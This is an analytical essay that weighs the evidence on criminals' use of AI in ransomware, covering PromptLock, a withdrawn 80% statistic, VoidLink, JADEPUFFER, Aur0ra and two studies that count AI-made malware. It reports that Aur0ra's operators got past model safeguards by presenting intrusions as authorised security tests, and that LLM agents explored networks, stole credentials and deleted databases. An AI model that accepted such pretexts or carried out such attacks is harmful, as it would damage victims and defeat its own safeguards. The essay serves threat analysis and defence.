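In August 2025 the Slovak antivirus company ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which it had found on VirusTotal and named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). PromptLock was AI-integrated malware that carried fixed prompts, sent them to an open-weight OpenAI model, and ran the scripts the model wrote in reply. The scripts listed the victim's files, inspected them, copied some out and encrypted them.

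The program turned out to be a university experiment. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues built it under the name "Ransomware 3.0" to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. They uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, where ESET's researchers found it. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its article but maintained that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

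ESET has a point, because its article said that nobody had seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Even one of the corrections, Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, missed this and says that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild", security jargon for use against real victims. But ESET also wrote that its discovery showed how malicious use of AI tools "could supercharge ransomware", and people are much more likely to repeat "first AI-powered ransomware" than "not spotted in actual attacks".

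The second and worse episode involved a paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, which claimed to have analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker belonged to the cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan School of Management. The other two authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

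The paper linked 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that it described as using AI. That number equals the sum of all the attacks it lists for eight groups, so the paper counted every attack by a group it had labelled "AI-enabled", whether or not the attack itself showed any sign of AI. LockBit alone accounted for 815 of them. If LockBit did not use AI, the share falls to 52%.

The paper gave little evidence for these labels. For LockBit and three other large groups, its footnotes cite general CISA advisories about the group. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the footnote cites an article whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but most of the period the paper covered was before then. The footnote for FunkSec does cite a study of a group's use of AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks, less than 3% of the total. The paper's summary replaced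 the weak claim about groups that use AI with the claim that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks.

The paper also cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. Neither was part of the 80%, but the mistake made the paper notorious. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, told Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, that "not a single claim" in the paper was factual. Scholes dates the first generative AI model to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such models are older, but WannaCry did not use one.

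The press had repeated the figure before it was widely challenged. In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind wrote that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the groups concerned, then called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports, and said it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated. By then, according to Scholes, executives had used it to justify security spending.

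PromptLock had no victim, but IBM found Slopoly on a server that criminals had broken into, so nobody can dismiss Slopoly as a laboratory exercise. The paper's error is the more relevant warning. Anyone who used the paper's method today could class Interlock as an AI-enabled group because of one script, and then count every Interlock attack as AI-driven. The pages that tied Slopoly to DaVita and Saint Paul came close to doing this.

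### The sceptics, including IBM

No named expert appears to have publicly disputed IBM's account of Slopoly. The sceptics were talking about AI malware in general. Hutchins, of the security company Expel, told Scholes in April 2026 that he found the discussion of AI malware "annoying". He argued that a lack of malware had never held attackers back, although he accepted that AI speeds up some of their work. Tom Uren and the pseudonymous security researcher The Grugq titled an episode of their podcast *Between Two Nerds* "Why AI in malware is lame". Siegel and colleagues had cited a 2017 talk by The Grugq as a source for their idea of autonomous attacking agents.

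Two days before IBM's report, the threat researcher Selena Larson discussed a similar case on The CyberWire's *Only Malware in the Building* (2026). The people behind the Trust Connect malware had used an AI-generated website that was badly made and "didn't really work". Larson wanted to know whether AI was useful in the attacks where researchers found it, a question which also applies to Slopoly.

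IBM had also been sceptical. *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, an article by IBM editor Kosinski published around 2024, said that X-Force had yet to find criminals using AI to generate new malware in the wild. Ruben Boonen of X-Force said he had seen no demonstration of AI enabling something that was impossible without it. His colleague Kevin Henson thought that generated code would be less complex than human code, a prediction that looks dated after VoidLink. In late 2025 Kosinski hosted an IBM podcast, *AI slop in cybersecurity, OT security fails and lessons from the Louvre*, and its description raised the question of whether the industry had "lost the plot" on AI malware.

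For Golo Mühr, who wrote it, the Slopoly report was closer to a forecast coming true than to a reversal. He had said in Kosinski's article that malware is just malicious software, and that AI would become common in malware once it was predominant in software generally. Criminals, like other developers, would want a decent return before they adopted it. Kosinski supported this with a pattern from earlier IBM research, in which ransomware spread widely only after companies had adopted Microsoft's Active Directory, the system for managing accounts on a network. In 2026 Mühr observed that AI had made software much cheaper to write and that, "as expected", the same was true of malware.

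The tone of the company's advice did change. In the earlier article, Ben Shipley, another X-Force analyst, said that AI-driven attacks do not change the risk or the response for defenders, because malware behaves like malware whoever writes it. The Slopoly report said that AI would force defenders to "fundamentally rethink" their approach to security. Yet its recommendations were sensible measures that were not specific to AI: block ClickFix, favour behaviour-based detection and search for traces of Hive0163.

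### Can a weak example support a good warning?

People who issue early warnings can reasonably reply to sceptics that the first examples of a new kind of attack will usually be clumsy, and that defenders who wait for an impressive one will start too late. Raz made this argument about his own prototype. He said in NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* that it would not work outside a laboratory, but that real attackers were probably already building something similar. Google gave this some support in November 2025 when it listed five malware families with AI capabilities, although one was PromptLock itself and most of the others did not use AI to rewrite their own code. Siegel defended the withdrawn paper in a similar way. TechRadar, citing a report by the news site The Register, quotes him as saying that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware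 was growing and that somebody should find a way to measure it.

Siegel's defence is much weaker than Raz's. Few of the critics would deny that criminals use AI more than they did, and better measurement is a good idea, but neither point supports the paper's figure. That figure was wrong, so it should not make anyone more confident that criminals' use of AI has grown, even if it has.

Raz's argument partly holds for Slopoly. A mediocre script from an experienced group is a good reason to look for more such scripts, and preparing for them adds little work when defenders should be taking the same steps anyway. But it doesn't justify buying a new class of product or telling a board of directors that ransomware has changed fundamentally. Bad warnings also do harm, because an analyst who remembers PromptLock and the 80% figure may discount the next announcement, even if it has better evidence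 behind it.

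## Other attacks in which criminals used AI

Before IBM's report on Slopoly, investigators had described malware that a model wrote and a campaign of break-ins that a model helped to plan. By November 2026, they had also described three extortion operations in which a model seems to have carried out much of the intrusion.

*3AM Hits European Schools*, a case report by Baciu for the antivirus company Bitdefender, distinguishes AI that helps make malware, as with Slopoly, from AI that runs an attack. The first kind of case is relevant to IBM's claim that criminal groups are adopting AI, and the second to its forecast that agentic attacks would follow.

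### Tools that a model wrote

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that, until late 2025, solid evidence of AI-generated malware mainly involved inexperienced criminals, such as the ransomware group FunkSec, or programs that largely repeated what open-source malware could already do.

FunkSec is a poor precedent for Slopoly because beginners who get a model to write malware gain a new ability, whereas Hive0163 saved some time at most. AI may be helping both kinds of criminal, but the two effects need separate evidence.

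The scripts that IBM cites in support are a closer match. Unit 42, the investigations team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered them from a ransomware attack but does not name the group or the victim. The attackers had used them to distribute their programs, coordinate movement between machines and weaken security software. Besides the thorough comments and templated variants, Unit 42 noticed fallback logic, which provides alternative steps if the preferred one fails. It described the result as "machine-like execution across hundreds of systems", which saved the attackers time and effort.

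But a script runs in a machine-like way on hundreds of systems whether a person or an AI wrote it. Automation saved the time during the attack. AI could only have saved time beforehand, while the attackers were writing the scripts, and Unit 42 doesn't estimate how much. This case makes it more likely that other ransomware groups use AI-written code, as the group behind Slopoly did, but it provides little evidence of how much they gain from it.

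The same Unit 42 report describes a much less capable criminal, who had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for extorting money with it. The criminal had an LLM write a strategy with deadlines, then recorded a threatening video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the text word for word from a screen. The LLM made the threat coherent but did not improve the attacker's technical ability.

The evidence about VoidLink is much better, because Check Point found out how the developer had worked. VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux with its own C2 system, rootkits (components that hide malware deep in the operating system) and more than 30 plug-ins for use after a break-in. Check Point's analysts at first thought that a coordinated team had spent months on it, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026).

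The analysts changed their minds because the developer had carelessly left a directory open on a server. It exposed the source code, a large set of planning documents, and files that an AI coding tool called TRAE had saved automatically. The TRAE files contained parts of the developer's original instructions. The planning documents, written in Chinese, divided the work among three teams and set out schedules and coding rules, but the analysts had seen the malware grow far faster than scheduled. They concluded that a model had written the plan and that the developer, probably working alone, had then used a model to build the framework from it in stages.

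The earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025. According to a test report, VoidLink was working by 4 December. To test its explanation, Check Point gave the leaked specifications to the same coding tool, and the model slowly produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

VoidLink therefore has the dated development records that Slopoly lacks, but nobody can say exactly how much time AI saved. An AI model wrote the 30-week schedule in the documents, and no human team did the same job for comparison. The developer also started from a small existing codebase. The analysts' first impression is better evidence that AI saved a lot of time. Before they knew how the developer had worked, they mistook roughly a week's output for months of work by a team.

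Check Point describes no victims, so VoidLink shows what a capable developer can build with AI, but not what difference AI makes in an attack. It is also hard to reconcile with the view IBM expressed two months later that AI was not yet likely to make malware noticeably more sophisticated.

### The intruder who kept asking for advice

In the FortiGate case, a model helped plan the attacks as well as write the tools. AWS found that a Russian-speaking intruder, or a very small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The intruder did this without needing a flaw in the firewalls, by searching the internet for exposed login pages and trying commonly reused passwords where the owners required no second proof of identity.

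Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a description of the network behind it. The intruder used these to enter victims' networks and, in several organisations, copied the credentials of every account. The intruder then targeted backup servers, which ransomware groups often attack so that victims cannot restore their files. AWS saw this as possible preparation for ransomware but did not report that the intruder deployed any.

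The intruder used at least two commercial LLM services, one for writing tools, planning attacks and general assistance, and the other for help when stuck inside a particular network. The intruder once submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. The resulting plans included estimates of time and the chance of success.

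A person still had to carry out the plans, and often could not. According to AWS, the commands were technically accurate, but the intruder struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and could not work out why an attack had failed. In notes, the intruder recorded repeated failures against patched systems and closed ports, and admitted that one victim's key systems were "well-protected". After such failures the intruder usually moved on to an easier target.

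AWS concluded that AI had let someone with limited skills operate on a scale that used to require a larger and more skilled team. The evidence that the intruder used AI is strong, because it includes plans and notes as well as code, but the comparison with a larger team is the researchers' judgement. Criminals were using automated tools to try common passwords on exposed login pages long before LLMs, so the number of firewalls is not a good measure of what AI added. It also overstates the number of victims, since AWS found clusters of firewalls that seemed to belong to the same organisation or service provider. AI probably helped more once the intruder was inside an unfamiliar network, but AWS called the results there "shallow".

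### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of agentic ransomware. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that an LLM drove "end-to-end". Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER, but many later reports used the name for the AI agent, the program that lets a model act on its own output.

The agent got into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications with LLMs. It searched the server for passwords and for keys to cloud and AI services, then explored the surrounding network. The real target was a second server, which held a company's production database and a service that stores settings for other programs. The agent created an administrator account there, encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then began deleting whole databases.

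Sysdig had no access to the agent or its instructions, so its researchers inferred the model's role from the more than 600 commands it sent. Many contained comments explaining their purpose, and some ranked databases by the expected return from deleting them. People rarely annotate commands they will use only once, but on its own this would be the same kind of stylistic evidence as in the Slopoly case.

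The timing is more convincing evidence of AI use. When a login with the new administrator account failed, the agent sent a 15-line correction for the likely cause 31 seconds later, and the next login worked. Other corrections were just as specific to the error. A fixed script could have reacted that quickly only to errors its author had foreseen, and a person probably couldn't have diagnosed an unforeseen error in half a minute.

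Clark also reports that the model understood and acted on text "planted" on the target. That word and a reference to a file captured inside a "jail" suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy for studying attackers, although Clark does not call it one. A decoy would explain how Sysdig got such a complete record of the commands. The second server seems to have belonged to a real company, and Clark's account of the damage there comes from the commands that Sysdig captured.

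The company probably lost its data for good. The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once without saving it or sending it anywhere, so Clark concluded that paying would not have recovered the settings. The agent evidently read the output of its other commands, so its logs may contain a copy of the key, but the victim could not count on that. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already backed up the deleted databases to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

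This was poor ransomware, because victims have no reason to pay a group that cannot restore their files. The ransom note may also have given the wrong Bitcoin address. The address is a standard example in developer documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it.

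Within about a week, Clark had qualified the claim that the attack was autonomous. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reprints the start of a TechCrunch story, quotes an interview in which Clark said a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and pointed the agent at its target. Someone had also stolen the database credentials in an earlier compromise and supplied them to the operation.

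Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes another objection from Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. Walton thought the human operator looked like an amateur because they had let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. Walton also worried that coverage that left out the operator would lead people to blame the AI and imagine attacks in which no human chooses the target.

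These objections narrow Sysdig's claim but do not refute it. Choosing the victim and supplying the password were important, but the model still seems to have done the technical work from the first break-in to the ransom note. The lack of confirmation is a more serious problem. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, the victim, the police and other security companies had not confirmed the attack, and Sysdig sells products that detect attacks of this kind. In an article last updated in October, Brandefense (2026) still described the attack as reported by a single vendor.

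The attacker soon returned to the same Langflow server with better ransomware. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) connects the two attacks by the contact address in their ransom notes. The new program could encrypt about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which can be expensive to rebuild. When the agent failed to download the program onto the target, it wrote and revised a series of scripts to get round the problem and had a working version in under six minutes.

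The new ransomware also protected its keys with a public key, as Interlock does, so the operator could presumably restore a paying victim's files. Whoever built it fixed the worst mistake of the first attack within weeks, which makes Walton's description of an amateur less convincing. But the server still had the same flaw after Sysdig published its findings, which is another hint that it was a decoy, in which case the second attack destroyed nobody's models.

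### Agents with human supervisors

The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware divided its work between people and AI agents, and some of its victims ended up on its leak site. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes an investigation by Sophos. In late August, Sophos recovered files from the group's use of Cursor, an AI coding tool. The files show operators giving agents login details, a route into a victim's network, and an objective.

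The agents mapped the networks, looked for passwords in shared folders, documents and backups, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks they gained control of the system that manages all the accounts. The group later named three of those victims on its leak site. People first broke into the networks themselves, and they also deployed the ransomware at the end.

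In between, the operators' supervision of the agents varied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the operators sometimes gave only a goal, such as finding out what a user was allowed to do. At other times they specified the tool or told the agent to follow an attack plan they had generated earlier.

The operators got past the models' safeguards by describing the intrusions as authorised security tests or diagnostic work. They used Cursor's own model and others from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot. Unlike Slopoly, Aur0ra is good evidence that the companies' safeguards failed, because investigators have both the operators' instructions and signs of what the agents did with them.

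The case also has more support than JADEPUFFER. Markovic notes that Gambit Security and CloudSEK published their own analyses of Aur0ra's operations, so the account does not depend on Sophos alone. The two analyses are not fully independent of each other, however, because both apparently used the same exposed directory.

It is less certain that the attacker used AI in Baciu's own case, published on 3 November 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation broke into a school in the UK, then reached other schools by using ordinary Windows tools to set up domain trusts, which let accounts from one network log on in another. Both sides need the right settings, and one wrong detail makes the trust fail. Baciu thought this work suited a model, which can read an error message and try again, but called that an interpretation and not a finding.

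Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so much of its evidence that the attacker used an AI model comes from timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one part of it 49 seconds later, and switched to a different Windows tool after another 47 seconds. Over nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the attacker changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu inferred that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries.

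One of the attacker's commands also called the school's backup software using a port and a login method that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, as if written from memory. This kind of mistake is typical of an AI model, although a careless person could have made it too.

The steady delays are reasonable evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that it ran them. Someone who pasted each error message into a chatbot and copied back the answer might also take about a minute each time, whether the change was small or large. Baciu acknowledges that a person may have done this. That explanation is less plausible for JADEPUFFER, whose commands sometimes came 12 or 19 seconds apart.

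### How much the AI did

The table puts the cases roughly in order of how much of the attack, as opposed to the making of tools, the model handled.

| Case | What the model did | What people did | Main evidence of AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopoly | Probably wrote a backdoor | Ran the attack | Style of the code | Attack ended in ransomware, probably as it would have anyway |
| Unit 42's scripts | Probably helped to write them | Ran the attack | Style of the code | Scripts ran on hundreds of systems |
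| VoidLink | Planned and wrote most of a framework | Set the requirements and tested the result | Leaked development files | Working malware, no victims described |
| FortiGate intruder | Wrote tools and planned attacks | Carried out the plans | Attack plans, notes and code | More than 600 firewalls compromised, no ransomware reported |
| 3AM | Probably wrote and corrected commands | Chose the tasks and perhaps pasted in the commands | Timing of retries | Attacker reached several schools |
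| Aur0ra | Explored networks and took control of some | Broke in, set goals and deployed the ransomware | Instructions and files from the coding tool | Three of the victims named on the leak site |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | Carried out the technical steps | Chose the victim and supplied servers and a password | Comments and timing of commands | Data probably lost, with no way to restore it by paying |

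Using more AI did not make extortion more effective. The model did the largest share of the work in JADEPUFFER's first attack, which left the operator with nothing to sell. Aur0ra's operators used agents for the laborious middle of the attack and kept control of the steps that payment depends on. That looks like the more practical arrangement for extortion, at least with the models criminals had in the summer of 2026.

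Aur0ra is also much better evidence than Slopoly for IBM's idea of AI as a force multiplier. Aur0ra's agents did work that an operator would otherwise have to do, such as searching documents for passwords. If one operator can supervise agents in several networks, the group can attack more victims with the same number of people. Sophos' findings make this plausible, but they don't include a count of the group's attacks before and after it began using agents.

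None of these attacks required a new technique. Clark wrote that JADEPUFFER's individual methods were neither novel nor sophisticated, and Baciu found nothing new in the 3AM attacker's toolkit. The FortiGate intruder relied on weak passwords. In this respect, IBM was right that attackers can benefit from AI without becoming more inventive.

### IBM's forecast

IBM predicted in March 2026 that agentic attacks would come after AI-generated malware. The prediction was right about criminals. Sysdig reported an agentic attack less than four months later, and by early November there were two other likely cases.

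IBM's March forecast was not very bold, because it required only that criminals copy a method state-backed hackers had already used. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic report on a Chinese state-backed group that used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. AI handled 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign, and people intervened at only a handful of decision points. IBM also gave no dates, so a slower spread would not have proved it wrong.

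The evidence that groups progress through stages is mixed. Aur0ra fits the idea well. According to Markovic, Sophos noticed that the group used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and then added others, and suggested that the change came as the group moved from building tools to conducting intrusions. JADEPUFFER went in the opposite direction, starting with an agent that improvised its commands and returning with purpose-built ransomware. Criminals who can rent a capable agent do not need to generate malware first.

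There is also no good evidence that Hive0163 has gone beyond Slopoly in its use of AI. Sophos and AWS reported no use of AI in the group's other attacks of early 2026. Other criminals are known to have gone further.

Investigators also disagree about how much has changed. In *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a Unit 42 interview published after the February report, Andy Piazza, who directs the team's threat intelligence, said that Unit 42 had not seen "a meaningful shift in capabilities" from AI-enabled attacks and described the campaigns so far as early efforts without major impacts. Piazza's colleague Richard Emerson gave more emphasis to the growing scale and sophistication of AI use, and mentioned a case of agentic ransomware that operated throughout the attack but was "not fully autonomous".

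Piazza's view is compatible with IBM's if IBM means that AI lowers the cost of attacks and increases their number. The cases in the table do not show whether this is happening, because they describe how individual attacks worked and do not estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

A list of confirmed cases grows over time even if AI-assisted attacks stay rare, and it grows faster when more investigators look for them. To know how common these attacks are, researchers would have to examine a large set of attacks by the same standard, including those with no sign of AI.

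Sophos reviewed 12 months of cases from its managed detection service, in which its staff watch customers' networks for intruders. Of the 86 cases up to 29 June 2026 that had been tagged for AI involvement, Sophos confirmed hostile AI activity in 34. It did not confirm the other 60% or so, which is a good reason to distrust any count that nobody has checked case by case.

The 34 cases include four that Sophos added from other investigations. In one of these, criminals used a fake website for Anthropic's Claude to deliver a backdoor. They used AI's popularity as bait, which doesn't require any AI, so the 34 cases are not a count of attacks that AI carried out. Another case involved a backdoor that someone had built with an AI coding agent, which is much more like Slopoly. Calculating a rate for AI-assisted attacks would require separating these two kinds of case, then dividing the number of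 AI-assisted attacks by all the cases the service handled that year.

Broad definitions of AI involvement can produce very large numbers. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could cover anything from a phishing email that a chatbot polished to an agent that took over a network, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks resemble Aur0ra. The 80% figure in the withdrawn paper by Siegel and colleagues also came from a broad definition.

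The known cases are also a skewed sample. Check Point learned from an open directory how VoidLink was made, AWS read the FortiGate intruder's files on an unprotected server, and an exposed directory revealed some of Aur0ra's work. Sysdig may have caught JADEPUFFER in a decoy. Criminals who protect their servers and tidy their code would rarely appear in such a list, and Check Point asked how many other sophisticated frameworks people had built with AI without leaving a trace. AI-assisted criminals may therefore be more common and more skilled than the known cases suggest.

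Publicity can make AI-assisted attacks seem more common than they are. Security companies have more reason to write about an attack that looks like the first of its kind than about another ransomware case in which people did everything by hand. Piazza thought that AI-enabled campaigns were more prominent in the media than among actual attacks. The February report from Piazza's company is unclear about how widely attackers use AI. It says that in 2025 they moved from experimenting with AI to "routine operational use", but also that they are "still early in their adoption".

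## How much AI-made malware reaches real networks

Two security companies have tried to measure how common AI-made malware is by counting malware files, which should give a better idea than a list of investigated attacks. Palo Alto Networks found that very little AI-enabled malware had reached its customers. Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files with traces of AI and concluded that AI had become a routine part of how attackers write malware.

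### Twelve files out of 405

The Palo Alto Networks figure comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The researchers gathered 405 files from VirusTotal, published research and WildFire, the company's service for running suspicious files in a sandbox. They then searched for the files' hashes in telemetry from customers' machines and found 12, about 3%. In a separate search of files that customers' firewalls and machines had sent to WildFire, they found roughly 15 to 20.

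Unit 42 defined "AI-enabled" broadly. A file qualified if AI was a working part of the malware, helped to deliver it or simply featured in its branding. The collection ranged from LLM-controlled ransomware to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. It also included malware written by AI, but Unit 42 does not explain how it identified such files. For FunkSec's ransomware, it relied on the judgement of other researchers.

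FunkSec accounts for most of the 12. The study's text mentions seven versions of FunkSec's ransomware, but the file list at the end has eight, which is the number needed to make 12.

The other four files are less closely connected to AI. A fake recipe app installed a backdoor, and Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" without saying how it involved AI. A fake Dropbox installer carried a backdoor called Oyster. Unit 42 says that criminals use AI to write such installers, but gives no evidence that they did so here. Earlier reporting had linked a program that delivered the Rhadamanthys information stealer to an AI-enabled infection chain, and a disguised Windows component had arrived alongside AI-themed bait. On a strict definition, the only clear case of AI-written malware among the 12 is the work of one gang in the first week of January 2025.

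Seven builds in six days is weak evidence that a model was doing the work, though Unit 42 thought it pointed to one. Programmers often compile a program several times a day to test changes.

The 3% is also a share of files, not of attacks, and one widely distributed program can matter more than hundreds that nobody uses. The fake recipe app was a single file, but it turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

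### The other 97%

Unit 42 sorted the files it did not find on customers' machines into three groups. The largest was research code, such as ransomware with a payment address from which no one could ever withdraw the money. Another group was files that companies had uploaded while testing their own defences. The third was ordinary malware that used AI brands as bait.

Criminals do use malware of that last kind. Unit 42 itself calls these files "real threats to the people who download them", so its claim that 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal goes too far. The data support only its narrower statement that it found no evidence of them reaching its customers. Someone who downloads a fake chatbot at home is unlikely to be running a security product designed for companies.

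The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary malware. Unit 42 does not report what share of 405 conventional samples from the same sources would have appeared on its customers' machines. If that share were 30%, AI-enabled malware would be unusually rare in practice. But it could also be 3%, because criminals often alter their files for each target, as Interlock does, and any one company protects only some of the targets.

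Unit 42's numbers cannot support SecurityWeek's headline, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Unit 42 measured neither how fast criminals wrote the malware nor how often it succeeded compared with other malware.

Unit 42 reports that its products detected and blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers started from files already identified as malware, so the 405 samples could not include a program that no one had recognised. For FunkSec, Unit 42 reports only that there were alerts for every version "that executed on an endpoint", which leaves unclear how far some of them got before the product stopped them.

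### Whether the count includes Slopoly

Slopoly cannot be one of the 12, because Hive0163 used it in early 2026. Although the study came out in August 2026, its records from customers' machines cover only December 2024 to June 2025. Unit 42 does not say whether Slopoly was among the 405 files or when it collected them. Any files that first appeared after June 2025 could not have shown up in the records, so including them would have lowered the percentage.

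Even with newer records, this method would probably have misclassified Slopoly. The hash IBM published is for the redacted copy it uploaded to VirusTotal, so it would not match the script on the victim's server. A search for that hash would find nothing, and Slopoly would be counted among the 97% that apparently never reached a target.

Slopoly would also have looked like research code by Unit 42's criteria, which include a single upload by a security research organisation and verbose logging "that no operational threat actor would leave enabled". IBM is a security research organisation, and Slopoly kept a detailed log during a real ransomware attack. Both criteria are reasonable rules of thumb, but here they would have led to the wrong conclusion.

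### What Arctic Wolf counted

Arctic Wolf searched for traces that AI leaves in files. Its researchers wrote YARA rules, search patterns that flag files containing certain text or features, and ran them on several malware repositories. The rules matched 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026.

Some of the rules look for strong evidence that a model wrote the code. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, marks its web sources with a distinctive citation tag, and the researchers found such tags inside malicious code. A person seems unlikely to have typed these by hand. About 8% of the matches contained code for calling an LLM while the program runs, and about 7% contained a key for an AI service. Such code and keys show that a program uses AI, or was meant to, but not that a model wrote it.

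Other rules are much weaker. The most productive one looked for emoji in Windows batch files and similar scripts and accounted for 30% of the matches. A broader emoji rule added another 9%. Chatbots often use emoji, as do many young programmers. Arctic Wolf does not report how often its rules flag human-written code or how many files it searched.

The researchers read only 92 of the files closely. They chose files that covered the main scripting languages, unfamiliar behaviour and distinctive clues about who wrote them, so the sample is not random. More than half of the 92 had filenames beginning with "deepseek", which is good evidence about those files but cannot be extended to the other 22,000.

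Arctic Wolf also found that signature-based antivirus software did not flag 39% of the files at the time of collection. It took this as a sign that much of the malware was new in structure or built to evade detection. That is plausible given an experiment in *MalGEN* (2025), in which researchers had several models generate malware and submitted it to VirusTotal, which scans each file with more than 75 antivirus engines. Depending on the model, 43% to 48% of the samples were not flagged by any engine, although the researchers' own analysis showed malicious behaviour in several stages.

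But a file with no detections may also be harmless or broken. Some of Arctic Wolf's samples could never have worked. For example, some Python scripts crash before doing anything malicious because they try to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. Arctic Wolf says little about how it established that the undetected files were malware, and neither study gives the detection rate for new scripts that people wrote.

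Some of the malware was clearly in use or ready for use, because several of the accounts it used to receive orders or stolen data were still live when Arctic Wolf collected the samples. The company linked 1.4% of the files, a little over 300, to known groups, and attributed the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors". Some of the unknown actors may be experienced criminals, since Arctic Wolf argues that AI-written code hides clues to who wrote it, so such criminals may account for more than 1.4% of the files.

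The monthly count jumped from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March and then leveled off, rather than growing steadily as the report's summary might suggest. It averaged about 1,870 a month from March to August and about 1,760 over the following six months. Arctic Wolf connects the jump with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January, but there are no figures from before the release, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump came from DeepSeek. Arctic Wolf also warns that the monthly data are incomplete. The plateau could mean that criminals' use of AI had stopped growing, or that newer models and more careful users were leaving fewer of the traces the rules look for.

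### How both results can be right

Arctic Wolf counted files that ended up in a repository, while Unit 42 counted files that reached particular companies. Thousands of people can experiment with AI-written malware even if very few of their programs ever reach a corporate network.

The two companies were probably also looking at different victims. Arctic Wolf's collection includes programs that steal Discord and Roblox accounts, mostly from individuals, while Unit 42's telemetry comes from organisations.

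The 39% covers only signature-based detection, so it is also consistent with Unit 42's claim to have blocked everything. Unit 42's products also ran files in a sandbox and watched what they did. Arctic Wolf reports that its product, which does not rely on signatures, stopped most of the samples in laboratory tests before they could run. Both companies conclude that AI-written malware still behaves like malware.

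Each publisher also has a commercial interest in its result. Palo Alto Networks sells the products that blocked all 12 files, and Arctic Wolf sells an alternative to the signature-based antivirus that missed 39%. These interests may have influenced which figures they put in their summaries.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals use 1,000 new malicious programs in a year, and AI models wrote 300 of them. Of those 300, 100 are clumsy and full of signs of AI authorship, while the other 200 are indistinguishable from human-written code. Researchers and security testers make another 900 AI-written programs that nobody uses in an attack. All 1,900 programs end up in public collections. A security company whose customers encounter a tenth of the criminals' programs then tries to count the AI-written ones.

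| Kind of program | Used in attacks | In public collections | Recognisable as AI | Seen by the company's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy AI-written malware | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Well-made AI-written malware | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Malware written by people | 700 | 700 | 0 | 70 |
| Researchers' and testers' programs | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The company finds 1,000 malware programs recognisable as AI-made in the public collections and 10 of them on its customers' machines. It could truthfully report that only 1% of known AI malware reached its customers, even though models wrote 30% of the malware that criminals used.

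If researchers upload another 1,000 test programs, the figure falls to 0.5%, even though the criminals have changed nothing. If the company instead examines the 100 programs that its customers encountered, it will recognise 10 as AI-written and report 10%. That is a better estimate, but only a third of the true share, because the company mistakes the well-made AI programs for human work.

The search rules could also overcount. If the collections also held a million scripts written by people, whether harmless or malicious, and the rules wrongly flagged 1% of them, the count of AI programs would rise by 10,000. Nobody can tell from Unit 42's or Arctic Wolf's figures which error is larger.

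### Newer evidence

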